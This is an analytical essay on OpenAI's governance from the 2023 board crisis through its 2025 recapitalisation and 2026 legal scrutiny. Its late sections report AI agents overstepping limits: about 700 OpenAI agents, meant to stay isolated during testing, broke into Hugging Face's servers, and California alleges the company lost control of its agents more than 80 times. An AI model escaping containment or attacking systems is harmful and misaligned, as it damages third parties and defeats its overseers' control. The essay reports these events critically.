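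Altman's side could not be sure of winning either. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that when Altman asked Murati during those days whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she texted back, "Sam this is very bad".

### How others read the outcome

Several commentators reached a milder version of Warzel's conclusion. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, wrote that the side with the money "usually wins". Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, argued in Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that capital has usually prevailed when people had competing visions for an innovative product. "Usually" is easier to defend than "always", because one case cannot show that money always wins, and Musk's failed bid for control is a counterexample.

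Another difficulty is that Aspan's article appeared around midday on 21 November, when Altman was still supposed to be going to Microsoft. He went back to OpenAI instead, and Warzel drew much the same lesson from that. If money wins whether Altman leaves or returns, the claim is little help in predicting events. Money would have lost only if Altman had not returned and most of the staff had remained under Shear. That was unlikely by Monday, but it was not absurd on Friday afternoon, before a weekend had passed without the board explaining itself.

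Pistor wrote in *In AI, capital wins again*, carried by Gulf Times, that it was "safe to assume" Microsoft would ultimately be calling the shots, because Altman owed it his job. OpenAI did need Microsoft's approval for its 2025 recapitalisation, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud business in the process, and the Amazon deal followed six days later. Microsoft had influence, but less control than Pistor expected or Warzel and Hao had feared.

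Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, saw the episode as proof that employees have power, and he welcomed that. His view fits November 2023 better than an explanation based on investors alone, since Microsoft's offer would have meant little if nobody had wanted to follow Altman. Whether employee power is good news depends on what the employees want. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and OpenAI soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling very powerful AI. Campbell left later that year after the company dissolved her safety team. None of these departures forced the company to change course. Employees have leverage when nearly all of them want the same thing, but a minority worried about safety has little.

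Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, was more concerned with what the outcome meant for oversight. In June 2023 Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes Ord's response after the reversal: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Ord's objection holds even if the directors were wrong about Altman, acted on thin evidence and handled the firing badly. Altman had offered their power to dismiss him as a reason to trust OpenAI, and when they used it, the decision was reversed in less than a week.

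## A few people in charge: Warzel's later argument and who controls OpenAI now

Ord was worried about the directors' power over Altman, but six months after the crisis Warzel wrote about everyone else, who had never had such power. Warzel (2024), in *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, argued that a small group at OpenAI was building a technology to remake society and did not think it needed society's permission. The essay does not mention the board crisis, but it seems fair to infer a connection, because the directors of 2023 were the people with a duty to represent humanity inside the company, and most of them had gone by May 2024.

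### A voice like Scarlett Johansson's

According to Johansson's lawyers, Altman asked the actor in 2023 to license her voice for a digital assistant, and she declined. He asked her team to reconsider two days before OpenAI presented the assistant in May 2024 as part of a new model, GPT-4o. OpenAI went ahead with a voice named Sky that many listeners thought was alarmingly close to Johansson's. On launch day Altman posted the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant, and Warzel called the post "reasonably damning". Altman denied that Sky's voice was a copy and said OpenAI had cast another actor before contacting Johansson, but he withdrew the voice "out of respect".

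Warzel saw the dispute as a small version of how generative AI works. Companies train their models on text and images from the internet, mostly without asking the people who made them. In Warzel's reading, they excuse this by treating copyright as minor compared with their goal of building a superintelligence that could end the need to work, or end life on Earth. Warzel found the same attitude behind OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers such as Axel Springer. A tech executive compared these deals to a hostage situation, since publishers who refused could expect AI companies to take their work anyway.

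Some of Warzel's best evidence came from OpenAI's own staff. In autumn 2023 a Dutch group of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, posted a video of three employees answering questions. Asked about jobs, Jeff Wu, an engineer, said it was "kind of deeply unfair" that "a group of people can just build AI and take everyone's jobs away", and that in some sense nobody could stop them right now. He suggested raising awareness, getting governments to care, or joining OpenAI to have one of the few jobs left. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo added that AGI would make everyone incredibly wealthy if people shared the proceeds even roughly equally. Warzel replied that there was no evidence people would.

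Warzel called this "the unvarnished logic of OpenAI" and summarized Wu's answer as advice to get on board, which is harsher than what Wu said. Wu, an engineer, called the situation unfair and wanted governments to get involved, which sounds more worried than arrogant, and an off-the-cuff answer on YouTube isn't company policy. Still, Wu worked at OpenAI and could not think of a way for outsiders to stop it, which is most of what Warzel needed for his argument.

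Warzel ends the essay by accusing the industry of a "manifest destiny" mindset, after the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America and right to do so. He accepts that any transformative technology needs a few people confident enough to ask the rest of us to adapt. But he objects that AI companies already think of the future as theirs, so they don't feel they are stealing when they take what they need to build it.

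### What the casting records leave standing

The Washington Post soon weakened Warzel's main example by reporting on records showing that OpenAI had hired another actress before Altman approached Johansson, as Altman had said. So OpenAI cannot have hired that actress as a substitute after Johansson refused. The records do not show why Altman went back to Johansson two days before the launch, and his "her" post suggests he at least enjoyed the resemblance. But enjoying the resemblance is a much smaller offence than copying someone's voice after she has said no.

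Warzel had hedged, writing that the accusations would validate wider suspicions "if true". The wider argument does not depend on Sky anyway. AI companies trained on other people's work without asking, whoever voiced the assistant. (A court might decide that the law allows this, but the authors still would not have consented.)

The way the dispute ended is a bigger problem for the essay. Its subtitle says AI is happening and "you can't stop it", yet Johansson objected and OpenAI withdrew the voice within days. In an NPR interview from the same week, *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy*, Warzel gave a decent answer. He said that Johansson is powerful and famous, and that people were wondering what the companies would do to "little old me". A novelist whose books are in the training data can sue, but probably can't embarrass OpenAI into changing course in a week.

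NPR's host also asked what would happen next. Warzel thought successful lawsuits over copyright or the use of people's likenesses might slow the companies a little, but that only a stall in the technology itself could slow them much. He did not mention regulators. If the breakthroughs continued, he doubted that anyone could stop the companies while there were "investors and people using the tools and money to be made". This is close to the argument of "The Money Always Wins", but adds the role of users.

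It is unconfirmed whether Warzel has since extended or revised the argument, on Galaxy Brain or elsewhere. The Atlantic returned to OpenAI's nonprofit mission in May 2025, in an article by Matteo Wong rather than Warzel. *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* (Wong, 2025) described the company as "great at getting what it wants", with or without that mission.

### Should democratic countries' companies lead?

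OpenAI's leaders have a reply to Warzel. Altman told Warzel's colleague Ross Andersen in 2023 that AI would ideally be a project of nations. He said that in the world as it is, citizens of liberal democracies should cheer for OpenAI over authoritarian governments. The company still talks this way. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, and described part of the job as supporting "the buildout of democratic AI".

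If powerful AI is coming whatever OpenAI does, it matters who builds it, and a company subject to courts and elected governments is a better choice than a dictatorship. Warzel did not really answer this argument. He told NPR that the race with China was a "very convenient" excuse and that nobody knew whether AI could become something like a weapon. But a convenient argument can still be correct, and his doubt about AI as a weapon looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026.

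But the argument only favours an American company over the Chinese government, and gives no reason to prefer OpenAI to Google or Anthropic. Democratic countries are also safer places to build AI largely because the public can restrain whoever has power, so the argument gets weaker each time a company resists restraint. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harms as long as it published safety reports and did not cause the harms recklessly or intentionally. After the July break-in, however, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's past year.

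Altman now sounds closer to Warzel. In April 2026, after two attacks on his home, he wrote that "Power cannot be too concentrated", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In June he argued against letting a handful of companies or governments control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Whether he means it depends largely on who can overrule him.

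### The plan to end nonprofit control

Altman rejoined the board on 8 March 2024 along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. So when Warzel's essay appeared, Altman was again a member of the board that supervised him.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's supervision. A public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

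Two state attorneys general stood in the way. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, Kathy Jennings legally represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI that means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted. She can therefore sue OpenAI's board on humanity's behalf. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities there.

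In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), largely agrees, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company made several changes because of those talks. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

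OpenAI was in a hurry partly because of money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed in April 2025 to invest $40 billion, but some of that depended on a restructuring, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. This probably gave the attorneys general more leverage, since a long court fight could have cost OpenAI that money.

### What the recapitalisation changed

The attorneys general agreed not to object in October 2025, in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, compares the result with the old structure and the abandoned plan:

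| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |
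| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

At the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the business, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI. The warrant gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Outsiders would find this hard to check because OpenAI had not fully disclosed the terms of the old caps or the warrant. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed.

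The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, through a special class of shares that only the Foundation's board can give up. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, may attend the Group's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

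The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with shareholders, who can do so by a two-thirds vote but cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share counts equally, shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation to outvote it in October 2025, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacements. So investors could remove a director they thought cared too much about the mission, but they could not easily take over the board.

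A more serious weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the deal closed, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The nonprofit could dismiss the Group's directors, but its own directors would then be dismissing themselves or one another. California requires people who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but this seems unlikely to solve the problem.

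Investors got most of what they wanted. They have ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and the company can go public. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer stop at AGI. But the December 2024 plan did not go through as proposed, because the law gave two attorneys general a say and they used it. They were much harder to pressure than the directors of 2023. Their offices did not depend on OpenAI's employees, and Microsoft had no share sale or computing contract to use as leverage against them. Their review also lasted a year, while the directors had a weekend. Investors got nearly everything that the attorneys general did not insist on protecting, so Warzel's claim that money "always" wins has a real but narrow exception.

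### The new rules in 2026

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman looks like at least an attempt to do so. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, according to KPBS (2025). Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit gives Bartlett some support. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted.

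Not For Private Gain (2026) describes a July break-in in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated during testing. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

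The committee's power to halt releases was little help here because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also formally oversees development, so it could have intervened if it knew about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it, and found no public evidence that its part-time directors had any dedicated staff. The 2023 directors had a similar problem because they relied on Altman to tell them about safety approvals.

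In July, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Their banks are also OpenAI customers. In September, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment met a condition of the 2025 agreement about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable.

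Christiano's appointment put a strong critic on the safety committee, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. If a simple majority can still act, six directors would have to agree to do anything drastic, and at least four of them would also be directors of the business. An initial public offering (IPO) could add to the pressure on them. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for one in June. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's rights would survive an IPO.

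Courts are another possible check. Musk wanted a judge to remove Altman and undo the move to a for-profit business, but the judge dismissed the case after the jury found that he had sued too late. The dismissal left largely unresolved whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

The attorneys general are also still scrutinising OpenAI. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice subpoenaed the company a year after the state approved its recapitalisation. California sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company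 of stonewalling its investigation. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, even if its executives and investors object. That would be a much stronger limit on OpenAI's leaders than Warzel foresaw when he spoke to NPR. But the nonprofit structure would deserve little credit, because California brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies, and the Foundation is a defendant alongside the business it controls.
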